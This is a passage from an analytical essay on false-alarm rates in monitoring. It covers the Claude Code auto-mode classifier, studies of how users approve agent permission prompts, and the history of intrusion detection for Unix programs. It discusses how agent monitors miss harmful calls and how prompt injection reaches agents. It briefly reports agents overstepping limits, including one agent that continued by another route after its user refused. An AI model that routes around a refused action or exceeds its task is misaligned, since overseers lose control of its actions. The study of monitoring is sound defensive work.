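A false positive rate means little without its unit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier (here, a language model with written rules about what to block) decides whether risky tool calls may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 calls from the company's own staff. This rate is per call, and a run can contain hundreds of calls, so it can't be compared directly with 29.3%.

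If each harmless call has a chance *f* of raising a false alarm, independently of the others, then a run of *n* calls has at least one false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

For *f* = 0.4%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 4% after 10 calls, 18% after 50, 33% after 100 and 87% after 500. In practice, false alarms probably cluster, because an agent that breaks a rule once may well break it again in the same task. Fewer runs would then contain a false alarm, but those runs would contain more of them. The formula is therefore a rough guide that probably overestimates how many runs contain a false alarm.

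Converting a per-session rate to a per-call rate requires the number of calls in each session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions a customer for whom about 10% of sessions included a blocked action. That figure includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, and it can't be compared with the 0.4% without knowing how many calls those sessions contained.

The number of false alarms per day also depends on volume. Axelsson's rate of 1 in 100,000 is per event, so 100,000 events a day produce one false alarm. If the same rate applied to each of the million records that make up those events, it would produce ten. At a rate of 29.3% per run, someone who starts ten agent runs a day gets about three false alarms, and a company that starts 1,000 gets 293.

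The base rate must use the same unit as the detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose again that one run in 1,000 is subverted, and that each run has 50 calls, of which an attack needs only one. Then one call in 50,000 is harmful. Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of a small set of real dangerous actions. If its per-call rates are combined with the per-run base rate, 17% of alarms appear to be real, but with the correct per-call base rate the figure is 0.4%.

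### What people do with many alarms

When Axelsson wrote, nobody had tested how false alarms affect people who review intrusion alarms. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) took up the question with 52 volunteers at a university. They played junior analysts and judged 50 simulated alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities. For one group half of the alarms were false, and for the other 86% were. (These are shares of alarms, not false positive rates in the sense used above.)

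Both groups recognised most of the real alarms, with medians of 83% and 86%. But among the alarms that participants passed on to a senior analyst, the median share that were real fell from 80% to 33%, and the median time for the task rose from 13.4 to 18.8 minutes. Much of the fall in precision, which was counted as worse performance in the experiment, may be due to the base rate. People who see more false alarms have more chances to pass one on, and the average share of correct decisions was almost the same in both groups (75% and 76%). The sessions also lasted only about an hour, so they are weak evidence of how people perform over months of work when real alarms are very rare.

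Security teams can face much worse odds. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed four years of network alerts at an American supercomputing centre with a nine-person security team. The centre had 115 million alerts, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day, and only 0.01% related to successful attacks. Despite this volume, the alerts could not reveal four of the 11 successful attacks in the period. The number of alerts is also a poor measure of the number of attacks, because one compromised server set off more than 1,000 alerts.

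At least 27% of the alerts concerned attacks that failed, and 49% were "benign triggers", in which a rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 security practitioners and also found that most supposed false positives were benign triggers. These alarms are a particular problem for declared specifications. More accurate matching cannot remove them, because the behaviour did break the rule, so somebody has to change the rule or give the monitor the context that explains the exception. A recent survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), still lists Axelsson's constraint among the main causes of alert fatigue, the tendency of overloaded analysts to miss real attacks.

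Users of agents face the same problem when they are asked to approve commands. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto-mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, such effects would have to be very large to explain the whole gap between the testers and the classifier.

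Prompting people less often does not necessarily make them better at rejecting excessive actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Some participants reviewed every action, some saw only the actions a model had escalated, and some first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Those who wrote rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but when prompted about one of the seven excessive actions, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for those who reviewed every action and 46% for those who saw only escalated actions.

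Their rules were in effect small declared specifications, and 114 of the 140 were set to "ask", so most decisions still went to the user. Participants in this group had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Yan cautions that the approval rates are not a clean randomised comparison, because each participant's rules determined which prompts appeared.

Evidence from ordinary work points the same way, though it is harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in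 general. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, but they had no direct measure of code quality, and more approvals would be reasonable if the agents improved.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, 80 of which involved automatic approval by users who might otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Tool makers should therefore be wary of treating past approvals as permission for future actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

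### Making false alarms cheaper or rarer

Axelsson's requirement assumes that every alarm takes up a person's attention. Forrest and colleagues describe a Linux extension called pH (for "process homeostasis") that avoided this by slowing suspicious programs down instead of stopping them or alerting somebody. It delayed a program's system calls according to how many recent calls had been anomalous. An isolated anomaly caused an imperceptible delay, but the delay grew exponentially when anomalies came close together. Real attacks tended to produce delays of hours or days. Many network connections time out long before that, so the delay alone blocked many attacks, and an administrator had time to step in. Users could override the occasional long delay that pH imposed by mistake.

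A graduated response makes false alarms less harmful, so the owner can tolerate a much higher false positive rate, but it does not make an alarm more likely to be real. Forrest and colleagues note that the idea remained controversial. It depends on attacks producing more anomalies than ordinary mistakes do and needing many calls to cause harm. An agent can send all of a user's money to a stranger in one call, and delaying that call helps only if somebody reviews it in the meantime.

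Auto mode has a different graduated response. When it blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the job. The session stops for human review only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Anthropic points out that even a 0.4% false-positive rate per call would be a serious problem in long tasks if each false positive ended the session, but in auto mode it usually leads to one retry. The agent may also look for a way round the boundary, however. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, saw the agent continue by another route, and could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

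Another approach is to follow a fast filter that flags too many calls with a slower check. Auto mode's filter gives a quick yes or no and wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless calls. The model then reasons at length about only the flagged calls, which lowers the rate to 0.4%. However, the share of dangerous actions missed rises from 6.6% to 17%, on a test set of just 52. If one call in 10,000 were harmful (again an assumption), about one alarm in 910 would be real after the filter alone and about one in 49 after both stages, a large improvement that would still leave most alarms false. Both stages also use the same model and almost the same input, so the second can easily repeat the first's mistakes.

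Analysts can also rank alarms and review as many as they have time for. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, scored each alert by features such as how many different rules had fired on the same machine around the same time. One of their eight datasets came from a rule-based monitor of system calls on 44 production servers, where six rules produced 15,060 alerts in a week that included a simulated attack. The rules' severity levels ranked these alerts no better than chance, but the combined score separated real alerts from false ones almost perfectly.

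Across all eight datasets, the combined score ranked a random real alert above a random false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for severity levels. At a centre with 24,000 alerts a day, though, that rate would still leave an average real alert ranked below about 1,900 false ones. The score also uses later alerts, which a monitor doesn't have when it must decide whether to block a call. With only earlier alerts, the average fell to 75%.

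The remaining reply is that attacks on agents may not be so rare. Axelsson thought intrusive activity would have to reach perhaps 30% to change the conclusion, and that a site with so much of it would have a serious problem anyway. With the rates from Kekatos and colleagues, half of the alarms are real when the base rate is also close to 30%. But there are reasons to expect more attacks per run than Axelsson assumed per audit record. A run is a much larger unit, an agent may read text from many strangers during it, and a single instruction planted in a page can reach every agent that opens the page. If the monitor is also meant to catch agents that overstep of their own accord, runs in which they do count towards the base rate too.

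It is uncertain how common attacks and agent misbehavior are in practice, and figures that look like base rates often are not. Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions, but only among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Even without knowing the exact base rate, an operator can raise the share of attacks among the runs it checks most strictly by applying the strictest rules only to runs that have read untrusted content. Prompt injection cannot occur in the other runs, so exempting them removes false alarms without missing any such attack. Those runs still need another check for agents that misbehave on their own.

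## Experiments with hand-written specifications for Unix programs

In the 1990s two research groups wrote specifications for Unix programs by hand, hoping to catch new attacks without the false alarms that learned profiles raise when behaviour is rare but harmless. One group was at the University of California, Davis. The other consisted of R. Sekar, then at Iowa State University, and engineers at the telecommunications company Bellcore (later Telcordia). Both groups caught most of the attacks they tried, but their evidence about false alarms is much weaker.

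### From known flaws to intended behaviour

*Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* (Ko, 1995) explains that the Davis group looked for an alternative to attack signatures because the flaws in privileged programs were often subtle and hard to find, whereas the purpose of such a program was much easier to find out. *Automated detection of vulnerabilities in privileged programs by execution monitoring* (Ko, Fink and Levitt, 1994) therefore proposed comparing audit trails with specifications of each program's security-relevant behaviour. Ko developed the method in a doctoral thesis supervised by Karl Levitt and Manfred Ruschitzka.

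Ko's thesis describes several ways to write a specification. The writer can allow only the operations that the program needs for its job. The writer can also focus on one important property, such as preventing two programs from editing a file at the same time, or start from a known or suspected weakness in the program. Only the first approach seems likely to catch many attacks that nobody has thought of.

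### A specification for `rdist`

The Unix program `rdist` keeps copies of files up to date on other machines. To replace a file, it writes the new contents to a temporary file, sets that file's owner and permissions, and renames it to the final name. A flaw let users trick `rdist`, which had superuser rights, into changing the permissions of another file. In the attack Ko studied, that file was the system's command shell, which then ran with superuser rights no matter who started it.

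Ko's first specification for `rdist` allows the following operations and treats all others as violations:

| Operation | Condition |
|---|---|
| Open a file for reading | Anyone may read the file, or this run created it |
| Open a file for reading and writing | It is a device, such as a terminal |
| Create a file, directory or symbolic link | It is in the temporary directory or the user's home directory |
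| Change a file's permissions | This run created the file |
| Change a file's owner | This run created the file, and the new owner is the user |
| Rename a file | This run created the old name, and the new name is in the user's home directory |

To check these conditions, the monitor has to store information about earlier events. An audit record on Solaris, the version of Unix that Ko used, gives the operation, the process, the user and the file. It identifies the file by path and by inode number, which stays the same when the file's name changes. The record does not name the program, so Ko's monitor identifies it by tracking which process started which program. The monitor then sends each record from a run of `rdist` to an analyser that handles only that run. When the run creates a file, the analyser stores the inode number in a table. When the run later changes a file's permissions, the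 analyser raises an alarm if that file's inode number is not in the table. In the attack, the number belongs to the shell, which `rdist` did not create, so the analyser raises an alarm.

Ko also wrote a stricter specification that sets the order of operations. For each file, `rdist` must create a temporary file, may then change its permissions and owner, and must finish by renaming or deleting it. Both specifications catch the attack, but Ko notes that writing the stricter one requires a fairly good knowledge of how `rdist` works internally.

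The specification for `fingerd`, a server that answers requests for information about users, also controls which programs the server may run. The server's main process may read public files and start a child process. The child may read public files, use the terminal and run one program, `finger`. The Internet Worm of 1988 spread partly by making `fingerd` run foreign code, which this specification would have forbidden.

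### Several programs at once

Some faults occur even when each program acts properly on its own. For example, if an administrator edits the password file in `vi` while a user changes a password with `passwd`, one program can overwrite the other's changes.

Ko's language uses a grammar that describes several runs side by side and lets them share variables. For the password file, the shared variable is a counter that starts at zero. A run adds one when it opens the file to update it and subtracts one when it finishes. If the counter is already above zero when a run opens the file, the monitor reports a violation. A separate thread checks each run, and the threads sometimes have to wait for one another to apply events in the order they happened.

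A specification for one program can also restrict all other programs. The mail delivery program `binmail` creates a temporary file, and just before it does, another process could redirect the file's name so that `binmail` overwrites something important. Ko's specification therefore forbids every other process from changing what that name refers to until `binmail` has created the file.

### Ko's tests

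Ko wrote specifications for about 15 privileged programs and built a prototype that monitored one Sun workstation. Ko tested it with attacks on `rdist`, `binmail` and the mail server `sendmail`, and with a simultaneous edit of the password file. The flaws in `rdist` and `sendmail` were already fixed in Solaris, so Ko installed older versions.

The monitor raised an alarm in all four tests, and Ko noticed no slowdown. Ko reports a delay of about 0.06 seconds in the `rdist` test, but the two alarms are timestamped 0.07 and 0.14 seconds after the operations. `rdist` had already changed the shell's permissions when the alarm came, so somebody still had to undo the damage.

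The method worked in these tests, but they covered only attacks that the specifications' author already knew, so they don't show how it would do against unfamiliar ones. The specifications could catch every attack on these programs that Ko knew of, but Ko says nobody can guarantee they would catch all possible attacks. Ko reports no false positive rate.

### Rules that act before the kernel does

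Sekar, Bowen and Segal (1999), in *On Preventing Intrusions by Process Behavior Monitoring*, moved the check into the kernel, where a monitor can stop a call before it takes effect. In their language, every system call produces one event when the program makes the call and another when the kernel has finished with it. A rule combines a pattern of events with a reaction. Their rule for `fingerd` is:

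```
execve(f) | f != "/usr/ucb/finger" -> exit(-1)
```

A process calls `execve` to have the kernel run the program *f*. The condition after the bar holds when *f* is not `finger`, and the reaction after the arrow ends the process. If an attacker makes `fingerd` call `execve` to run a shell, the process ends before the shell starts.

Patterns can also cover sequences of calls. Privileged programs often check whether a user may open a file (`access`) and then open it (`open`). If another process swaps the file between the two calls, the program opens a file it never checked. A single rule can treat the two calls as one unit and end the run if anyone interferes between them.

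A compiler turns the rules into a finite-state machine with added variables. Sekar and colleagues chose a simpler rule language than Ko's grammars so that they could calculate in advance how much time and memory a check would need. Their language can express less, but they argue that the added variables make the difference small.

An administrator was expected to write the rules from a program's manual and published reports of attacks. Such a specification therefore partly describes the program's job and partly lists known dangers, which matters when judging claims that it detected unknown attacks.

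### The Air Force test

In 1999 the US Air Force Research Laboratory ran a live test of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Survivable Active Networks*, Bowen, Segal and Sekar (2001) report how their monitor performed. They had to defend the standard servers for remote login (`telnet`) and file transfer (`ftp`), and GlobalView, a program that the laboratory had written for the test and which contained numerous flaws. They received GlobalView's source code and a short manual, and had about a week to prepare.

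The hand-written specification for GlobalView had about 30 rules. Some were generic, such as a ban on 32 privileged system calls that programs like GlobalView do not need. Others were specific to GlobalView and limited which files it could read, where it could write and which network ports it could contact. One rule prohibited it from starting other programs.

The laboratory attacked GlobalView only with buffer overflows, in which an overlong input makes a program run the attacker's code, and used them only to start a shell with superuser rights. The monitor caught these attacks and the ones carried out through `telnet` and `ftp`, and it raised no false alarms. (The laboratory had asked for detection only, so the monitor let the attacks proceed.)

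Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their results proved little. The rule that caught the attack on GlobalView had occurred to them within a few hours. They say that harder attacks on `telnet` would probably have got past some of their rules, and that they did not know how demanding a test for false alarms the laboratory's normal use had been.

### The Lincoln Laboratory data

DARPA also paid for a larger evaluation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues describe it in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*. The test network imitated an Air Force base, with software simulating hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers who sent mail, browsed the web and logged in to other machines. The laboratory launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types while recording three weeks of training data and two weeks of test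 data. Systems from eight research sites raised fewer than ten false alarms a day, but they were poor at detecting new attacks, and all of them missed ten of the 58 types.

Sekar ran Bowen and colleagues' system-call monitor on the 1999 data after that evaluation, which had not included the monitor. The run used only the one Solaris machine's audit records, which contained 30 attacks of 11 types. Sekar started from the group's existing Linux specifications, refined them for each program that runs with superuser rights, added the site's own policies and used the training data to correct the result.

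The monitor then detected every instance of nine attack types and none of the other two. Bowen and colleagues give the detection rate as 82% in one place and 80% in another. Detecting 24 of the 30 attacks would be exactly 80% and detecting 25 would be 83%, so the lower figure is probably right. When Sekar added rules written for the two missed types, the monitor caught all 30. Because adding those rules was misuse detection, only the 80% is evidence of how well describing good behaviour works.

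Bowen and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the specifications contained no knowledge about attacks and that the result therefore shows what the specifications can do against unknown attacks. One generic rule checked for overlong arguments to privileged programs, which are a sign of a buffer overflow. At least nine of the detected attacks violated site policies, such as a ban on reading a directory named "secret" or on writing to certain directories through anonymous file transfer. Lincoln Laboratory had explicitly stated the policy on the "secret" directory, and Bowen and colleagues remark that several known attacks violate the policy on anonymous file transfer.

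The best evidence for their claim is an attack on `ps`, the program that lists running processes. This attack also used a buffer overflow, but it changed a file's permissions instead of starting a shell, and evaluators had considered it very stealthy. The generic specification forbids `ps` from changing the permissions of any file outside a short list, so the monitor would have caught the attack even without the rule about overlong arguments.

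The monitor raised no false alarms on the test data. Drawing on both DARPA experiments, Uppuluri and Sekar (2001) conclude in *Experiences with specification-based intrusion detection* that the method detects known and unknown attacks with very few false positives and takes only "modest efforts". But in a later paper, *Specification-based Anomaly Detection*, Sekar, Gupta and colleagues say that specifications are less effective than anomaly detection against novel attacks, especially attacks that probe a network or overload a service.

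### The work of writing specifications

How much effort a specification takes depends on how closely it has to fit the program. Ko found it fairly easy to list the operations of a privileged program with one simple job, but then had to translate each specification into a working analyser by hand, which was tedious for the long ones. Sekar's group used a compiler for this step, which turned the 30 rules for GlobalView into about 10,000 lines of code.

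Bowen and colleagues found that a generic specification with minor changes for each program stopped most attacks, while matching it more closely to the program's exact behaviour took much more work and added little security. This helps administrators who have many programs to protect, but the result partly reflects how simple the test attacks were. An attacker who avoids the usual signs, such as starting a shell, is more likely to get past a generic specification, and a closer match would then add more security.

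Other researchers continued to see the labour of writing specifications as a drawback. Giffin (2003) listed it as the main weakness of specification-based monitoring, and a high false alarm rate as that of anomaly detection. Caselli, Zambon and colleagues tried to derive rules for industrial control networks automatically from operators' documentation, because writing them took "substantial human effort" (*Specification Mining for Intrusion Detection in Networked Control Systems*).

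### What the specifications left out

The people who wrote these specifications knew the programs well and still omitted legitimate behaviour. Bowen and colleagues attribute the lack of false alarms in the test data to their work on the training data, which had already removed most of them, so the first drafts must have raised some. Most of the corrections concerned the files and directories that each program used, partly because the specifications came from Linux and the data from Solaris. Without the training data, an administrator would have discovered the same omissions through false alarms in daily use.

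Sites also differ in what they allow programs to do. Ko expected that variables in a specification could handle small differences, such as where a site keeps certain files. Larger differences could require separate specifications for the same program. For instance, a web server normally reads any file a visitor requests, but one site's administrator may want to confine it to a few directories.

There is less evidence about program updates. The laboratory attacked a slightly modified version of the GlobalView that Bowen and colleagues had studied, and their rules still raised no false alarms. Rules about what a program may touch can probably stay valid through many updates, because the program's job stays the same. Ko's stricter specification for `rdist` is more fragile, since an update that only reordered the steps would violate it.

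Permissions that are too broad are harder to notice because they cause no alarms. Ko could not specify which files `rdist` should update, because the user lists them in an input file whose contents do not appear in the audit trail. The specification therefore lets `rdist` replace anything in the user's home directory, including files the user never asked it to update. The specification could also cause a false alarm if the user had a good reason to update a file outside that directory.

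The same lack of information affected `passwd`, which should change only the entry of the user who runs it. The audit trail records that a program opened the password file but not what it wrote there. Ko (2000), in *Specification-based Techniques*, later solved this with a kernel monitor that could examine the data as well as the call. This remedy does not work for the login program, because its calls can look the same whether or not it has checked the password correctly. Ko therefore concluded that a list of allowed calls and files could not reveal a version altered to let certain users in.

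More detailed records would not have helped detect one of the two attack types that Sekar's specifications missed. In this attack, a user installed a program that regularly contacted an outside computer and sent it confidential information. The site allowed users to schedule programs and connect to other machines, and someone might do both to download news or stock prices. Bowen and colleagues could not find a rule about normal behaviour that would distinguish the attack from such downloads.

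They therefore wrote a rule that raised an alarm whenever a scheduled program connected to a remote server. It caught the attack, but it would also flag the person downloading stock prices. The rule raised no false alarms, but this suggests only that none of the simulated users had scheduled such a download. In the other missed type of attack, an intruder guessed the password of a guest account on the second try, which an honest user might also do.

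Bowen and colleagues also estimated on paper how well their host and network monitors would detect attacks on a wider range of flaws. They sorted 96 Unix security advisories, published between 1993 and 1998, by type of flaw. They expected to detect most attacks in categories containing 63 of the advisories, and some attacks in categories containing another 17. They had too little information to classify the remaining 16. The estimate is probably somewhat generous, because one category they marked "most" covers the misuse of a program's intended features, and they write that many of those attacks may be undetectable.

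### McHugh's critique and the false-alarm claims

McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, questioned whether the Lincoln Laboratory data could support any conclusions about false alarms. The laboratory had generated its background activity artificially to protect privacy. It claimed that this activity resembled traffic at real Air Force bases, but published almost none of the supporting statistics. If real users are more varied than simulated ones, a detector can perform much better in the test than in service. McHugh also objected that the developers of each system had run the tests themselves, and that the presentation of results favoured systems tuned to a known mixture of attacks and harmless traffic.

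McHugh's article deals mainly with the network data from 1998. It does not examine the Solaris audit records in detail or cover the Air Force's live test, so it does not directly refute the results of Sekar's group, but most of its objections still apply to the Solaris experiment. The same kind of simulated users produced the harmless activity, and the monitor's developers ran the test on data whose attacks Lincoln Laboratory had already listed. They also corrected their specifications using training data from the same network. If the simulated users repeated their habits in the test weeks, these corrections would have removed nearly all the false alarms the test could produce.

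The critique weakens the detection results much less. Several of the attacks used real exploit code against a real Solaris machine, and whether `ps` changes a forbidden file's permissions does not depend on how realistic other users' behavior is. Specifications may also suffer less from artificial data than learned profiles do, because people write them from the program's purpose and use the data only for corrections. But nobody in these experiments measured false alarms among real users over a long period, so this advantage is only a plausible guess.

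Even with realistic data, finding no false alarms would mean little without a count of the harmless events. If a monitor raises no false alarms in *n* independent harmless events, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% interval). To show that the rate is below Axelsson's 1 in 100,000, a test would therefore need about 300,000 such events. Bowen and colleagues give no count with their result. The audit files may well have contained 300,000 records, but records produced by the same few scripts are far from independent.

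## Experiments with profiles learned from traces or derived from code

Writing specifications by hand is laborious, and even experts left out legitimate behaviour. Two other groups tried to obtain descriptions of good behaviour without writing them by hand. At the University of New Mexico (UNM), Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji recorded what programs did in ordinary use. David Wagner and Drew Dean, in *Intrusion Detection via Static Analysis* (2001), worked out from a program's source code everything the program could do. Shu and colleagues trace the field's two main approaches largely to these groups. A recording tends to omit some harmless behaviour, which causes false alarms, while a model computed from the code omits nothing but also includes the code's flaws.

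### Measuring how far a run departs from its profile

The short trace that Hofmeyr and colleagues use as an example (open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap) gave a profile of four sequences with a window three calls wide. To illustrate detection, they change the sixth call from `read` to `mmap`:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, mmap, mmap

This trace also contains five windows. Three match the profile, but mmap-open-mmap and open-mmap-mmap do not, so the trace has two mismatches, or 40%.

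A simple count of mismatches works badly for a server that runs for months, because the count keeps growing. Hofmeyr and colleagues therefore also measure how different each new sequence is. For a sequence *s*, they find the most similar sequence in the profile and count the positions in which the two differ. If *d*(*s*) is that number and *k* is the width of the window, the strength of the anomaly in a trace is

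signal = (largest *d*(*s*) in the trace) / *k*.

In the example, each new sequence differs from its nearest neighbour in one of three positions, so the signal is 1/3. They admit that this distance measure is somewhat arbitrary and justify it only by its results.

The profile deliberately leaves out behaviour that is legal but not normal. Forrest and colleagues explain that many attacks introduce no foreign code but make a program follow a path in its own code that ordinary use rarely reaches, so a profile of all legal paths would accept them. Hofmeyr and colleagues make the same objection to Ko's specifications, since the writer of a specification can hardly know in advance which permitted actions will turn out to be normal.

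### Intrusions into three programs

In their 1998 study, Hofmeyr and colleagues first built profiles by running programs in as many ordinary ways as they could think of. They sent 112 artificial messages through the mail program `sendmail`, varying the length, content and route, and recorded over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of ten calls, the resulting profile contained only 1,318 sequences and took up about 9 kilobytes, although the 53 different calls in it could form more than 10¹⁷ sequences. The profiles of `lpr` and the file-transfer server `ftpd` were smaller. A small profile is a good sign because a program that produced nearly every possible sequence in normal use would leave almost nothing for a detector to flag.

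They then compared five successful intrusions with these profiles:

| Intrusion | Program | Flaw | Share of sequences that mismatched | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| syslogd | `sendmail` | An overlong log message made the program run foreign code | 17–30% | 0.7 |
| sunsendmailcp | `sendmail` | An option let local users add text to protected files | 25% | 0.6 |
| decode | `sendmail` | An old mail alias let outsiders change some files | 1–2% | 0.2–0.5 |
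| lprcp | `lpr` | Reused queue names let users overwrite files | 9% | 0.5 |
| ftpd | `ftpd` | A configuration error let users run programs with superuser rights | 38% | 0.7 |

The method flagged all five, although one run of the decode intrusion produced only seven mismatches. It also flagged two failed attacks on a patched `sendmail` and a fault in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other in a loop. Widening the window from about 6 calls to 30 made little difference.

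These results show that the intrusions differed from the uses the researchers had thought of. They don't show how often harmless use at a real site would also differ, because the artificial profiles had no false alarms by construction. Hofmeyr and colleagues also expected to miss some intrusions, because an intruder may cause no unusual calls when logging in with a stolen password, or when tampering with a privileged program's files from outside the program while it runs normally.

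### Two weeks of printing

To measure false alarms, Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded `lpr` in everyday use on 77 computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). These machines handled 2,766 print jobs in two weeks. The recordings had to be free of attacks, since a profile that includes an attack will accept it later. The one attack on `lpr` that the researchers knew of needs 1,000 print jobs in quick succession. They ruled it out because the site never had more than 200 jobs in a day. They acknowledge that this check is much harder for someone who doesn't know what attack to look for.

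That attack, lprcp, was also the only one available for setting the alarm threshold, so they chose a threshold that just caught it. They built a profile from 700 randomly chosen jobs, tested it on 2,066 others, and repeated this 100 times. The profiles averaged about one false positive per 100 jobs, or two a day at MIT. Doubling the training data to 1,400 jobs halved the rate to one a day. When they trained on the first 700 jobs in order of time, as a working system would, they got only six false positives in the other 2,066. This was a single trial, though, and the random selections seldom gave such a low rate.

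Print jobs averaged about 1,080 system calls each in a nearly identical set of MIT recordings that the UNM group published later. One false positive per 100 jobs is therefore about one per 108,000 calls, which would just meet Axelsson's requirement if each call counted as an event. But the study has no detection rate to compare with this figure, because the threshold guaranteed that the one attack would be caught. An attack with a signal as weak as decode's would have required a lower threshold, which would have caused more false alarms.

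The researchers looked into several of the false alarms and found something unusual behind each one:

- A machine lacked the special file through which `lpr` contacts the printing service, so the job probably never printed.
- A user printed a file through a symbolic link, which is a name that points to another file.
- A job came from a separately administered machine with a very different configuration.
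- A job was so large that `lpr` ran out of disk space for its log.

Three of the six alarms in the chronological test came from the missing file, and the other three came from symbolic links. Hofmeyr and colleagues argue that the missing file was a real fault, which would leave three false alarms. That is reasonable for an administrator who wants to hear about faults, but all six were false alarms for someone who wants to know whether an intruder has subverted `lpr`.

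They also recorded 1,234 print jobs on one computer at UNM, over 13 weeks. The two sites' profiles had little overlap (29% of MIT's sequences and 40% of UNM's), even though both sites used the same version of `lpr` and of the operating system. A profile from another site would probably raise many false alarms, so each site has to learn its own. Detection differed much less between the sites. The lprcp attack produced 17 anomalous sequences against the MIT profile, and 16 of them were also the anomalous sequences at UNM. Forrest and colleagues report smaller differences between profiles from later work, in which the same programs on three machines differed in 22–25% of their lookahead pairs (a looser record of which calls follow one another within a short distance).

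### Models of every path in the code

Wagner and Dean used static analysis, which examines a program without running it, to build a model of every order of system calls that the code permits, so the method needs no training. The monitor follows the running program through this model and raises an alarm when no path fits the next call.

Such a monitor should raise no false alarms, because a program that runs correctly always follows some path in its own code. The model includes the error handling for a full disk, for example, even if no disk has ever been full. But the model is hard to build when a program chooses which function to call only while it is running, or jumps straight back to an earlier point to handle an error. Feng, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2003) comment in *Anomaly Detection Using Call Stack Information* that Wagner and Dean had only rough solutions for these two cases, which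 made the model more permissive than necessary or left the monitor with more possible paths to follow.

Even an exact model of a program's code accepts more than an owner would want. In four of the five intrusions from the 1998 study, the attacker exploited a feature, a setting or a mistake that the program already contained. Only the syslogd intrusion clearly depended on foreign code. A model of the code would probably accept the calls in most of those four, while the learned profiles flagged all four. Such a model is suited to the narrower job of detecting that a program has stopped following its own code. In *Korset*, Ben-Cohen and Wool (2008) promise no false alarms from their static monitor for Linux and say that it can stop unknown attacks that inject code.

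The simpler of Wagner and Dean's models also accepts some paths that no correct run could take. Suppose a program calls the same function to write to a log in two places, one before it reads a file and the other before it deletes one. The model allows either a read or a deletion after the log entry, because it does not record which call produced the entry. It would therefore accept a run that enters the function from the first place and returns to the second. An attacker who has corrupted the program's memory may be able to cause such a run.

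Wagner and Dean's more precise model excludes these impossible paths by keeping a stack, a list of the functions that have started but not yet finished. According to Feng and colleagues, the monitor took more than 40 minutes per transaction for half of the programs tested. Mutz, Valeur and colleagues mention one `sendmail` transaction that took over an hour in *Anomalous System Call Detection*. The monitor is slow because it receives only system calls, so it often can't tell which branch the program has taken and has to keep track of every stack that fits. The number of possible stacks can grow exponentially.

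Wagner and Dean measured precision by the average branching factor, which is the number of potentially harmful calls that the model would accept next, averaged over the points in a run. A low figure means that an attacker has few choices at each step, but it does not measure the share of attacks detected.

Later researchers greatly reduced the overhead of running precise models. Giffin, Jha and Miller (2004), in *Efficient Context Sensitive Intrusion Detection*, derived such models from compiled programs, without needing the source code. Their analysis does not work for programs in interpreted languages, which run without being compiled first. Mutz and colleagues judge this method about as precise as Wagner and Dean's, with acceptable overhead in most cases. *Formalizing Sensitivity in Static Analysis for Intrusion Detection* proposes a model that removes the uncertainty about the stack,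 so the monitor has only one possibility to follow. According to its abstract, models without false alarms can still miss attacks.

### Where a call comes from

A monitor can also learn from normal runs which part of the program makes each call. Sekar, Bendre and colleagues (2001) did this with a finite-state machine in *A fast automaton-based method for detecting anomalous program behaviors*. Each state is a program location that made a system call during training, and each transition is a step from one such location to the next. The monitor can therefore distinguish between two `write` calls from different parts of the program, which the sequence method treats as the same.

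Feng and colleagues built VtPath, a detector that also records the call stack. When a program makes a system call, this stack holds a return address for each unfinished function, marking where the program will continue when that function ends. VtPath reads these addresses, so it doesn't have to infer which branch the program took. In the logging example, it would record which part of the program had requested the log entry and would flag a return to the other part.

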